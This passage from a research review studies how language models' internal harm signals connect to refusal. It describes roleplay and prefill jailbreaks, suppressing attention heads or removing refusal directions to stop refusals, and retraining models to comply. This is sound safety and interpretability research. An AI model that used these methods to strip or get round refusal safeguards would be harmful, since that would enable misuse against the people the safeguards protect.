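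He bases his claim on the shape of the refusal curve instead. The curve levelled off in the original 23 pairs and again in 19 new ones, and the interval at 16 directions lies well below the judgment figure of 0.66. This is reasonable support, but it compares an interval with a single estimate, and the new pairs were inconclusive on their own. They also provide no new test of the judgment curve, which comes from one set of pairs common to all the runs. The 19 new pairs were the only ones of 48 candidates to pass a screen for whether the model distinguished the two requests in a pair.

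The gap between refusal transfer and judgment transfer also depends on the layer at which the researcher copies the content. The table reports results for layer 16. At layer 12, the difference in OLMo-3 was much smaller, with refusal transfer at 0.43 and judgment transfer at 0.53. "Refusal uses only harm" may therefore describe a late stage of the computation better than the whole of it.

The measurements also track internal movement rather than answers. OLMo-3 is awkward for studying behavior because it refused only about 17% of the requests with the most severe harmful intent. On other sets of requests, it refused between 25% and 62%. Reblitz-Richardson argues that a model whose refusal responds to surface signs of harm should react weakly to intent. That may be right, but the best causal evidence still comes from a model that often doesn't refuse.

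One of his experiments complicates the separation of judgment from refusal. When he deleted the judgment direction from OLMo-3's states at layer 16, refusals of harmful requests rose from 62% to 74%. All 12 changed answers went from compliance to refusal, and deleting random directions changed no answers. Something along the judgment direction therefore influences refusal, although the swapping experiment found little moral content passing between judgment and refusal. He leaves open whether that influence comes from moral content or from another part of the refusal mechanism that lies nearby.

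Deleting the refusal direction in the same way raised the refusal rate to 78%, with 33 requests switching to refusal and 17 to compliance. By contrast, removing a refusal direction from the model's weights stopped it from refusing at all. Two ways of removing nominally the same information can thus have opposite effects, which is a reason not to rely on a single deletion experiment.

### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

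Reblitz-Richardson extended the comparison to three other models, with different results:

| Model | Refusal transfer, moral content | Refusal transfer, harm direction alone | Judgment transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.12 above refusal |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

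The OLMo-3 result did not hold in Llama, whose refusal used broad moral content about as much as its judgment did. This fits with another experiment, in which removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, removing the refusal direction changed accuracy by an amount within the range of the random controls.

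The evidence on Qwen is inconclusive. Its refusal responded to more than the harm direction, but the interval for the gap between refusal and judgment, based on 19 pairs, runs from −0.04 to 0.25 and so includes zero. The evidence on GPT-OSS is only correlational. During reasoning, its refusal direction had a similarity of 0.49 to the harm direction and 0.13 to the moral content that remained after harm was removed. These similarities are compatible with refusal using the harm representation but don't establish that it does.

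The models also differ in how early refusal is settled. In Llama, copying in harmless content had a consistent effect at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, probably because refusal is largely settled by that point. Copying in harmful content at layer 16 still moved the state towards refusal. A researcher who tested only that layer might have concluded that removing harm makes no difference to refusal.

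GPT-OSS decides later whether to refuse, and its reasoning can still change the decision. Forcing that reasoning to begin with an argument that the request was harmless reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat of the test. Forcing it to begin with an argument that the request was harmful made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests tried. These samples are very small, but they suggest that a test limited to the prompt would miss part of the decision in a reasoning model.

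In all three tested models, swapping the harm direction alone reproduced between a third and three fifths of the full effect on refusal. Refusal in these models therefore probably makes some use of recognized harm, at least on plainly worded requests. None of the swaps involved a jailbreak, so they don't show whether refusal still uses recognized harm during an attack.

### Harm features that drive refusal features

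Other methods also find a link. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, separated features for harm from features for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then suppressed the harm features and observed what happened to the refusal features later in the network:

| Model | Suppression of refusal features | After suppressing random features | Fall in probability of "I" | After suppressing random features |
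|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

These models usually begin a refusal with the word "I". Suppressing harm features made that word much less likely, so the features were contributing to refusal.

Yeo and colleagues found some features that appeared for all seven kinds of harm they studied and others that were specific to some kinds. In Llama, reversing the specific features did little to stop refusals. This probably doesn't count against the link between harm representations and refusal, because the researchers held the common features at their original values during the test. They suspect that specific concepts such as drugs or violence act on refusal through the common features. If so, the test would have blocked that effect.

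*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a more direct deletion experiment in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B. Deleting the harm direction at a middle layer substantially lowered the refusal rate, while deleting it at layer 4 or layer 30 changed the rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. This suggests that refusal depends on the harm signal at a particular stage. But the harm and refusal directions Chua and colleagues measured were closely aligned in the middle layers, so deleting one there may delete much of the other.

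The link between detection and refusal also seems to involve many parts of the network. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens in different ways. Frank looked for heads that turn detected content into refusal, using political censorship and harmful requests as test cases. In Qwen3 8B, the content became detectable at layers 15 and 16, and one head at layer 17 appeared to start the process that leads to refusal. Disabling that head reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

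Replacing the head's activity on a sensitive prompt with its activity on a matched ordinary prompt removed only 1.1% of the difference in how likely the model was to give the ordinary answer to the two prompts. This effect was still larger than in any of 10,000 random comparisons. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the corresponding head left all 30 refusals in place, and disabling 26 heads together reduced them to 18.

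Reblitz-Richardson found a similar spread in OLMo-3, where it took 67 heads to account for 80% of what attention specifically contributed to refusal. So when disabling one head doesn't change behavior, the harm signal may still be reaching refusal through the others.

### Separate axes for recognition and execution

*Knowing without Acting*, by Jinman Wu and colleagues, makes the strongest claim that recognition and refusal are independent. It proposes that safety depends on a recognition axis and an execution axis. Wu and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In early layers, the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity of about −0.9). In deep layers, they were about as similar as random directions. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that recognizing harm is tied to suppressing an answer in early layers, like a reflex, and becomes independent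 of it in deep layers.

The early part of this pattern may be a product of how they defined the axes. They compared the model's normal states with its states when the heads most important for refusal were switched off. Let $D_{\text{on}}$ be the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the normal model, and $D_{\text{off}}$ the same difference with those heads off. Up to scale, the axes are approximately

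$$v_{\text{recognition}} \approx D_{\text{off}}, \qquad v_{\text{execution}} \approx D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}.$$

The recognition axis therefore appears in the execution axis with a minus sign. If the heads only shrank the difference by a fifth, so that $D_{\text{on}} = 0.8\,D_{\text{off}}$, the execution axis would be $-0.2\,D_{\text{off}}$, exactly opposite to the recognition axis even with no reflex. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on these differences, so their axes won't match the formula exactly. Still, a strongly negative similarity is weak evidence of a special relation between harm and refusal. The near-zero similarity in deep layers doesn't establish independence, because signals along different directions can still affect one another.

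Their steering experiment is a better test, and it mostly shows a link. They wrote 100 prompts that could have an innocent or a harmful meaning and added the recognition axis while the models answered. This made the models treat many more prompts as harmful:

| Model | Treated as harmful, before → after steering | Share of these refused after steering | Share answered with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
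| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% → 42% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 74% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% → 96% | 93.8% | 6.2% |

Mistral and Qwen refused in over 90% of the cases they treated as harmful, so adding recognition of harm usually led to refusal. Only Llama fits the description of recognizing harm without refusing. Even in Llama's case, half the prompts asked for a story or a scene, and a model should not necessarily refuse to give a story a darker turn. Wu and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that the prompts did not break any rule.

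The figures for Mistral and Qwen count a refusal as treating the prompt as harmful, so the axis might have triggered refusals directly without changing how the models understood the prompts. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with refusal being completely independent of the harm representation.

Wu and colleagues found that amplifying recognition restores no refusals once the refusal heads are disabled. This does not show that refusal is completely independent of recognition, because recognition may affect the answer through those heads and have no effect without them.

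### An added harm signal that fades before the output

Refusal also appears to be separate from the harm representation in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many specialized subnetworks. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) computed the model's harm direction from harmful and harmless requests and its refusal direction from refused and answered ones. The two directions were nearly at right angles at every layer.

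They added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network and estimated, at several depths, how likely a refusal word would be. The log-probability changed as follows:

| Layer | Without steering | With harm added at layer 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

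The added signal made refusal more likely at first, but the effect had faded completely by the output. The refusal word had a log-probability near −38, so it was practically impossible at that point with or without steering. A reasoning model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the next word may be the wrong place to look for the decision. The loss of the effect therefore may not mean that the harm signal is disconnected from refusal.

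When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval: 50% to 78%). A random direction of the same size made it refuse only about 13% of them, and the harm direction made it refuse only 4% of harmless requests. So the harm signal controls refusal in this model, but its effect builds up as the model writes.

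The layer at which the signal is added also matters. In a separate comparison, adding it restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8 but only 29% at layer 14. This resembles the result in Llama, where changes to harmful content lost some of their effect past a certain depth.

These findings may not extend to ordinary chat models. Kompella and Mahajan's second model did not reason before answering, so they could not use it to test whether refusal depends on repeated steps. Their repeated steering also acted on the tokens the model was generating. It therefore shows that a harm signal during the reasoning and the answer can cause refusal, but not that recognizing harm in the request normally does.

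### Why steering can look stronger than the natural link

Harmfulness steering by Zhao and colleagues produced high refusal rates, especially in Llama 3, whereas the harm signal accounts for only a third of the effect in OLMo-3 and fades before the output in Sarvam-30B. These results need not conflict, because the experiments measure different quantities. Steering measures what happens when researchers add as much of the signal as they choose, while swapping content between matched requests measures how much difference the signal makes at the size the model itself produces.

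The two results are compatible if the link is roughly linear. In OLMo-3, the harm direction accounts for about a third of the difference between matched requests. Adding three times the amount by which those requests naturally differ along that direction would then have as large an effect as swapping all the content. Adding enough of the harm direction can therefore cause refusal reliably even when harm is only one of several influences on an ordinary request. The fading signal need not conflict with the steering result either, because Zhao and colleagues counted refusals in the models' answers, while the single-pass test measured the effect on one word.

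The evidence so far favors a link between the harm representation and refusal that varies in strength between models. It is unclear what happens to this link when a jailbreak works and the harm signal survives. In the formula, the attack could lower $b$, so that the same harm signal no longer suffices for refusal, or lower $\beta$, so that the signal has less effect.

The deciding experiment would measure how refusal responds to different doses of the harm signal on the same requests, with and without the attack. Researchers would take a harmful request and its harmless twin, apply the same attack to both, and use the difference between their states as the signal to add:

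| What the attack does | Response to more harm signal, compared with no attack |
|---|---|
| Outweighs the link | Each added unit has the same effect, but refusal needs more of them |
| Weakens the link | Each added unit has a smaller effect |
| Cuts the link | No amount has an effect |

Measuring only whether the model refuses would miss small changes, because a model that answers everything under attack gives the same result in all three cases at low doses. Researchers should measure the log-odds of refusing, and estimate them from complete answers because the effect can take many steps to appear, as in Sarvam-30B. They should also keep most doses within the range that occurs naturally.

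They would also need to remove any part of the added signal that points along the refusal direction, because otherwise they might restore refusal directly and mistake this for a working link between the harm signal and refusal. Adding signals of the same size in random directions would provide a baseline. Experiments that restore the harm signal under a prefill attack come close to this design. Reblitz-Richardson's estimate of 140 pairs suggests that the few dozen used so far would be too few.

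## Where the signal is lost between the request and the answer

A harm signal in the request can stop an answer only by influencing later tokens, first the template tokens that introduce the answer and then the answer itself. The signal seems to weaken before the answer begins in roleplay attacks, whereas in prefill attacks it can fail only once the answer has begun.

### Roleplay weakens the signal where the answer begins

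To follow the signal through a roleplay attack, researchers have to separate the effect of a request's harmfulness from the effect of the roleplay text. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) does this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one written to match its topic, grammatical form and requested output, then putting both into the same roleplay prompts. Any change that the roleplay makes to both requests alike cancels out in the difference between the model's internal states for the two.

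They tested four models on requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Without roleplay, the models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With roleplay, they refused about 10% or less, averaged over four roleplay prompts. For the internal measurements, the researchers kept only the harmful requests that a model refused without roleplay, and grouped them by whether roleplay removed the refusal.

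Let $r$ be the average difference between a model's states on harmful and harmless requests without roleplay, and $\delta$ the same difference with roleplay. The projection score is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and a score of 0 means that nothing remains along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score *harmfulness retention* when they measure it over the request's own tokens, and *refusal transfer* when they measure it at the template tokens that introduce the answer. These are the averages over the last quarter of the layers, with AdvBench first and HarmBench second:

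| Model | Retention at the request, refusal lost | Retention at the request, refusal kept | Transfer to the answer start, refusal lost | Transfer to the answer start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.14, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.11, 0.17 | 0.26, 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.30, 0.36 |
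| Qwen3 14B | 0.76, 0.88 | No refusals kept | 0.07, 0.09 | No refusals kept |

The successful and failed roleplay attacks look much alike at the request and differ only where the answer begins. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, retention at the request was even slightly higher when the attack succeeded. If these attacks worked by weakening recognition, retention should have been lower when they succeeded, so this is evidence against that explanation.

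The scores at the start of the answer are harder to interpret. If a model is about to answer both the harmful request and its harmless twin, a state that encodes whether it will refuse will barely differ between them. Low transfer is then partly just another measure of the model's failure to refuse, though it also shows that the model's state reflects this outcome before it has written a word.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that even when the models still refused, only 26% to 40% of the original difference remained. So roleplay removed most of the difference whether or not the attack worked, and what was left was sometimes enough for a refusal.

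The difference shrank and changed direction. In Llama on AdvBench, it kept 99% of its size at the request but only 29% at the answer start, where its cosine similarity to the original was 0.47. The shrinking seems to matter more. When refusal was lost, the difference shrank further in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and roleplay prompt, but its direction changed more in only 13.

Some of the high retention follows from the architecture, because roleplay text that comes after the request can't alter the request's states. Adding roleplay in the Llama and Qwen runs also removed a default system message, so the comparison mixes two changes, though Gemma shows the same pattern and its template has no system message. The groups of requests still refused under roleplay were small, sometimes only a few requests. But the gap in transfer persisted when Chowdhury and colleagues used a common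 reference for both groups and left out any roleplay prompt under which fewer than 20 requests were still refused.

### Restoring the difference restores refusal

To test whether these states influence the answer, the researchers added the missing part, $r - \delta$, to the states at the start of the answer and left the prompt unchanged. With the best settings, this restored 100% of refusals in Llama for all four roleplay prompts on both benchmarks, 76% to 100% in Gemma, and 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5.

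Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, the refusal rate rose by 99 and 100 percentage points for two roleplay prompts but by only 0.2 points for a third. Conversely, removing the component along $r$ from ordinary harmful requests without roleplay stopped up to 97% of refusals in Qwen2.5, but at most 34% in Qwen3.

These figures are upper limits because Chowdhury and colleagues chose the best layer and strength using the same requests they had used to compute $r$ and $\delta$. They describe the search as exploratory. The best strengths were also 1.5 to 3 times the missing amount, so the edit pushed the states past where they would have been without roleplay.

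A test on held-out requests is more convincing. In Llama, the researchers copied the outputs of three attention heads at layer 15 from a run without one element of the roleplay into the run that included it. Harmful compliance fell by 56 points (95% interval 50 to 63), and random groups of heads didn't produce a comparable drop. Copying in the opposite direction raised compliance by only 21 points. The attack's success therefore depends a good deal on these heads, but they only partly reproduce it on their own.

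It is less clear whether the edits restore sensitivity to harm. When the researchers shifted the states at the answer start towards their average without that element, refusals of harmless requests rose by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma, which looks more like a general push to refuse. The experiments show that the state at the answer start controls refusal, but not that a harm signal normally travels there from the request and that roleplay blocks it. Chowdhury and colleagues make the same distinction and describe the link as proposed.

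### Attention heads that respond differently to an attack

Even at a single token, an attack may weaken the signal in some parts of the network and leave it intact in others. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for this difference in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They traced the refusal direction in a middle layer back through the attention heads to estimate how much each head contributes to it at the end of the instruction. They then compared these contributions across harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbroken versions of those harmful requests, which the model answered.

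In Llama 3, 21 attention heads, most of them in the first four layers, contributed much less to the refusal direction under attack. Another 17, mostly in layers 5 to 12, contributed more, and 80 others that distinguish harmful from harmless requests changed little. Llama 2's heads divided similarly, into groups of 20, 19 and 43.

To test the weakened heads, Yin and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from the heads' outputs on plain harmful requests. Doing this to eight heads raised the share of successful answers from 0% to 95% in Llama 3 and to 82% in Llama 2. The same change to about 20 random heads gave only 4% and 10%. Suppressing a few early heads can therefore produce something like a jailbreak, though Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks work only in this way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) offers some support from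 Llama 2, where the eight heads with the most influence on safety had much less influence under several jailbreaks.

The claim about the heads that keep their signal is weaker. In Llama 2, average activation in the middle layers fell 44%, from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack. In Llama 3, it fell 28%. A substantial signal therefore survived in both models. Disabling the strengthened heads lowered it by a further 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so most of what survived had other sources.

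Yin and colleagues also calculated how much of each head's activity came from the words of the request and how much from the text that the attack added. The weakened and strengthened heads responded to the request in nearly the same way, but the attack text lowered the activity of the weakened heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the strengthened heads by about as much. The strengthened heads may therefore be detecting odd or suspicious prompts rather than continuing to register the harm in the request. The measurement also relies on a refusal direction, so calling the surviving signal "harmful features" goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

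The sample also included only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken one. This left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2 out of roughly 10,000 attempted attacks. The heads may look different under the many attacks that failed.

### Why the first words of an answer matter

Before these experiments, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few answer tokens. If the model begins with a refusal, it continues with one. If an attack gets the model past those tokens without a refusal, the training has much less effect on what follows. This is known as *shallow alignment*, and it explains why prefills work so well.

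The depth of the effect depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. Standard preference training still had some effect between tokens 20 and 100, but average suppression across three models was only 3.3, compared with 9.0 after a staged version.

Shallow alignment describes what the model writes but doesn't explain what happens to the harm signal inside the model. Prefill is a good attack for studying this because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

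### Prefill breaks refusal after the prompt

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, tested a short affirmative prefill on four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the prefill lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 1.00 to 0.03. In a sample of 48 of the resulting answers, an automated rule found substantive harmful content in 36. Kwon read the other 12 and raised the total to 45.

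A probe at the last prompt token gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The forced words come after the prompt, so the attack could not have changed this score. The signal was therefore strong before the attack took effect.

The same reasoning applies to the refusal signal, which Kwon doesn't emphasize. If refusal forms at the end of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues found, a prefill leaves that signal intact. The model reaches the start of its answer in the state that would normally lead it to refuse, but it still complies.

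Larger models resisted somewhat better. Under the same attack, Qwen2.5 7B still refused 24% of requests and Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, refused 15%.

### Restoring the harm direction during the answer

Kwon next added the harm direction back at different points in the answer. The experiment covered the forced words and the 18 tokens that followed, 22 positions in all:

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Strength at each token | Refusal rate |
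|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 3% |
| First answer position only | Normal | 9% |
| First half | Normal | 42% |
| Second half | Double | 6% |
| All 22 positions | Normal | 41% |
| All 22 positions | Half | 0% |

The first half of the window, only about eleven tokens including the forced words, was as effective as the whole window. The second half had almost no effect, even at double strength. The forced words were essential. When Kwon added the direction only to tokens the model generated, refusal stayed at 3% or less.

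The last row suggests that the strength must pass a threshold at each token, because half the strength at all positions had no effect. Only a test of the same doses without the attack would show whether the prefill weakens the link between harm and refusal or outweighs it.

A large change to a model's states can also stop it from complying without restoring any information about harm. Kwon found that replacing the whole state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful requests brought refusal back to nearly 100%, but so did replacing it with the average state for harmless requests. The model apparently falls back on refusing when something disrupts the forced opening.

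To control for disruption, the experiment uses random directions of the same size, at right angles to the harm direction. In a separate run at layer 12, the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases and the random ones in 14% on average, a difference of 34 points (95% interval: 22 to 46). At layer 8 the difference was 17 points. With a harm direction computed from different requests, the figures at layer 12 were 42% and 13%. The harm direction therefore has an effect of its own, but a third to a half of the raw effect could come from disruption. Individual random directions restored refusal in 0% to 60% of cases.

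A stronger intervention used the full difference between the model's states when it refused the plain request and when it complied under attack. Adding this difference over the early part of the answer restored 74% of refusals on new requests, while a random change of the same size restored none. It raised refusals of harmless requests by only 6 points. This result is weaker evidence about harm, though, because the states came partly from runs in which the model was already writing a refusal, so adding the difference may have supplied the refusal itself.

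### Ordinary continuation or active suppression

A prefill could prevent refusal by suppressing the harm signal. It could also work because language models continue text consistently, so a compliant opening makes a compliant continuation likely. The restoration experiments can't distinguish these explanations, since adding harm signal might restore refusal in either case.

Kwon blocked attention from the early answer tokens to the forced words, which raised the refusal rate in Qwen2.5 1.5B from 3% to 24%. The rate was 1% when an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked, and 4% when attention from later answer tokens to the forced words was blocked. So the forced words keep influencing the answer for several tokens, and part of the attack's success depends on that influence.

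The deciding control was to repeat the test in the base model, the version that exists before post-training. If the prefill worked by suppressing a safety mechanism, blocking attention to it should matter much less in a model that lacks one. But the effect was large there too:

| Base model | Harmful content under prefill | Attention to forced words blocked | Equal attention blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
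| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models therefore rely on the forced words in much the same way, which favors ordinary continuation as the explanation. Another result also fits. When Kwon forced the chat model to begin as if it were writing a poem, the model continued from that opening. It almost never refused the harmful request, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions.

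Safety training still makes some difference. When blocking attention took probability away from compliant words, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of it to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon interprets this as a small learned tendency to refuse, on top of a mostly general mechanism.

This is good evidence that continuation is enough to explain much of the attack, but it doesn't rule out suppression. Blocking attention restored refusal in only about a fifth of cases, so most of the attack's effect must come through other pathways. Kwon tested one of these, the MLPs' processing of the early answer tokens, and again found a similar effect in the base model. The base models may also be an imperfect comparison, since Orgad and colleagues found that pretrained Qwen models already refused some requests. In the 7B chat model, blocking attention reduced harmful content but did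 not clearly restore refusal.

### Harm still matters when the prefill is weak

With the full prefill, the model answers almost every request, so there is little variation for the harm signal to predict. Kwon therefore tried a less committal opening on 70 harmful requests. The model refused 41 and answered 29. The harm score predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.63 at layer 12 and 0.72 at the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted almost nothing, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54.

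The result suggests that the harm signal still pushes towards refusal under the weak prefill, and that a strong enough prefill outweighs it. If the weak prefill had cut the link between harm and refusal, the score should not have predicted anything. But 70 requests is a small sample, and choosing the best layer afterwards inflates the 0.72. The requests also differed in topic and severity.

The objection about token position also applies to this score. Kwon trained the probe at the last prompt token, so the score may measure how ready the model was to refuse.

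A control for wording speaks against that reading. Kwon sorted existing requests by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words, with 120 requests in each group:

| Requests | Refusal rate | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.04 |

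The model refused most of the harmless requests that contained alarming words, yet the probe gave those requests low harm scores. A probe for readiness to refuse should have scored them much higher. The two harmful groups received the same score, so the probe doesn't depend on a list of alarming words. But a 100% refusal rate could hide a small effect of wording on the model's behavior. In SmolLM2, which refuses less often, the rate was 66% with alarming words and 59% without them.

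The control doesn't address phrasing, which Wang and colleagues identified as the more serious problem. Both harmful groups came from AdvBench, and the probe's average score was only 0.49 on harmful requests from XSTest, which have a different style. The probe still ranked those requests above harmless XSTest questions with an AUC of 0.79, so it detects something related to harm, but much less reliably than its AdvBench scores suggest.

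The same control led Kwon to withdraw an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon had based the claim on a similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions, but over-refused questions with alarming words had lowered that similarity. Other low similarities computed from over-refused requests may have the same cause.

Kwon searched for a compact refusal mechanism and found none. Disabling any single attention head in Qwen2.5 1.5B left refusal unchanged. This need not contradict the result of Yin and colleagues, who changed eight heads together in a different model and made them counteract refusal instead of switching them off.

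### When the harm becomes clear only during the answer

Roleplay and prefill both leave a readable harm signal in the request. When an attack hides the subject, there may be no such signal until the model has started to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, using attribution graphs. These graphs approximate a model with more interpretable features and estimate how those features contribute to each output word. The researchers then changed some of the features in the real model to check the result.

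The prompt hid a dangerous word in a puzzle. Claude wrote out the word, gave some harmful information and then refused to continue. The graph showed that separate processes each contributed some of the letters. The model never combined them into a representation of the whole word before writing it, so it did not know the subject beforehand.

Writing the word was not enough to trigger a refusal either. Two features related to harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of their level for the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had represented the subject and the request for instructions but had not connected them. The relevant feature became strongly active only after the model restated the request in its own words. When the researchers artificially activated that feature at the earlier point, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general features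 for the same word had little effect.

Even then the model didn't stop, and just after restating the request it had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal. Once it had begun to give details, nearly every likely next word continued the sentence. The model refused at the start of the next sentence, where features for new sentences and features for harmful requests together favored a change of course. This resembles the continuation effect in Kwon's experiments, but here the model wrote the compliant opening itself.

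This case combines several failures. The model did not register the request as harmful, it put the pieces together late, and continuing its sentence then delayed the refusal. This is also a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, although attention seems important for the refusal at the new sentence. With the new-sentence features removed, the model mostly refused outright when the researchers held attention fixed, but went on complying when they let attention change.

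Other experiments, including Chua and colleagues' measurements under persona and rewording attacks, also find a stronger harm signal later in the answer, but it may not be readable at every token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that normally introduce an answer, inserted them partway through answers, and read the model's states there. Harmful and harmless cases became easier to separate as the answer went on, and the signal was far clearer at the inserted tokens than at the generated ones. A weak signal at an ordinary answer token may therefore only mean that researchers measured it at the wrong token.

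### Several weak points

Roleplay and prefill can't be exploiting the same weak point. Chowdhury and colleagues' repair would add nothing if applied to a prefill attack. The template tokens that introduce the answer come before the forced words, so the attack doesn't change their states. At those tokens, $\delta$ equals $r$ and the missing part is zero, yet the model complies. The puzzle given to Claude and the rewording attack that Chua and colleagues studied exploit another weak point, at the request itself.

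These attacks may still share a later stage. Once a model has begun to comply, for whatever reason, the text it has already written makes it harder to stop. Shallow alignment could therefore contribute to many jailbreaks, including those that begin with a different failure. If so, making refusal possible later in the answer would help against all of them, but it wouldn't create a harm signal where none had formed.

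The exact locations where the signal is lost are much less certain than the conclusion that there are several. Chowdhury and colleagues' main experiments use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the detailed work on attention heads comes mostly from Llama models of similar size. Kwon's single-author study runs its full set of interventions on two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only production model here, and the evidence from it is a single case. In larger or newer models, the signal may weaken at other layers or tokens. But the argument about prefill doesn't depend on size, because it follows from the order in which these models process tokens.

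## Whether reasoning reconnects recognition and refusal

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and sometimes it writes that a request is illegal or harmful. The model then generates its answer from text that includes that statement, so recognizing harm can affect the answer through the written reasoning as well as through the internal harm signal. Forcing a model to write a few words of compliance makes it go on complying, so writing a few words of concern might make it refuse. In GPT-OSS, a forced argument that a request was harmless reversed some refusals, so the written reasoning clearly has some control over the answer.

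*Stated recognition* means a model writes or reports that a request is harmful. Like refusal, it is a behavior, and it may not match the internal state that drives the answer. The evidence on whether stated recognition leads to refusal is mixed. A reminder to consider safety can restore refusal in some models that otherwise comply, but models that reason without a reminder often note the harm and then find reasons to help.

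### Retrained models that still judge requests correctly

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of removing refusals from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, training to imitate harmful answers, and removing the refusal direction from the weights. The resulting models all complied with nearly every harmful request, scoring close to 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

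The researchers then asked each model to judge the requests instead of answering them, rating how far a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The models retrained by reinforcement learning gave about the same ratings as the original models. They would carry out a request but, when asked separately, rate it as one an assistant should refuse. The models retrained by imitation had largely lost the ability to judge requests this way. Removing the refusal direction weakened this ability in Qwen but left it almost intact in Llama.

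To see whether the judgment could still influence the answer, Kabir and Tiganj added a short instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. Average harmfulness on AdvBench changed as follows:

| Retrained by | Qwen2.5 7B, without → with the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.00 → 1.00 | 5.00 → 2.70 |
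| Imitation | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

With reflection, the Qwen model that had kept its judgment went from full compliance to the lowest possible score, while the one that had lost its judgment barely changed. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that a model responds to reflection if it has kept its explicit awareness of safety violations, and they call the imitation models' response negligible.

The paper's results for Llama contradict this. The imitation model's harmfulness score fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points for the reinforcement-learning model, and it ended lower. So something other than retained judgment must explain at least part of the effect in Llama. The imitation model may have been too damaged to give a useful answer to a more complicated prompt. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems had dropped from 76.9% to 2.4%, and a muddled answer could score low on harmfulness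 without being a refusal.

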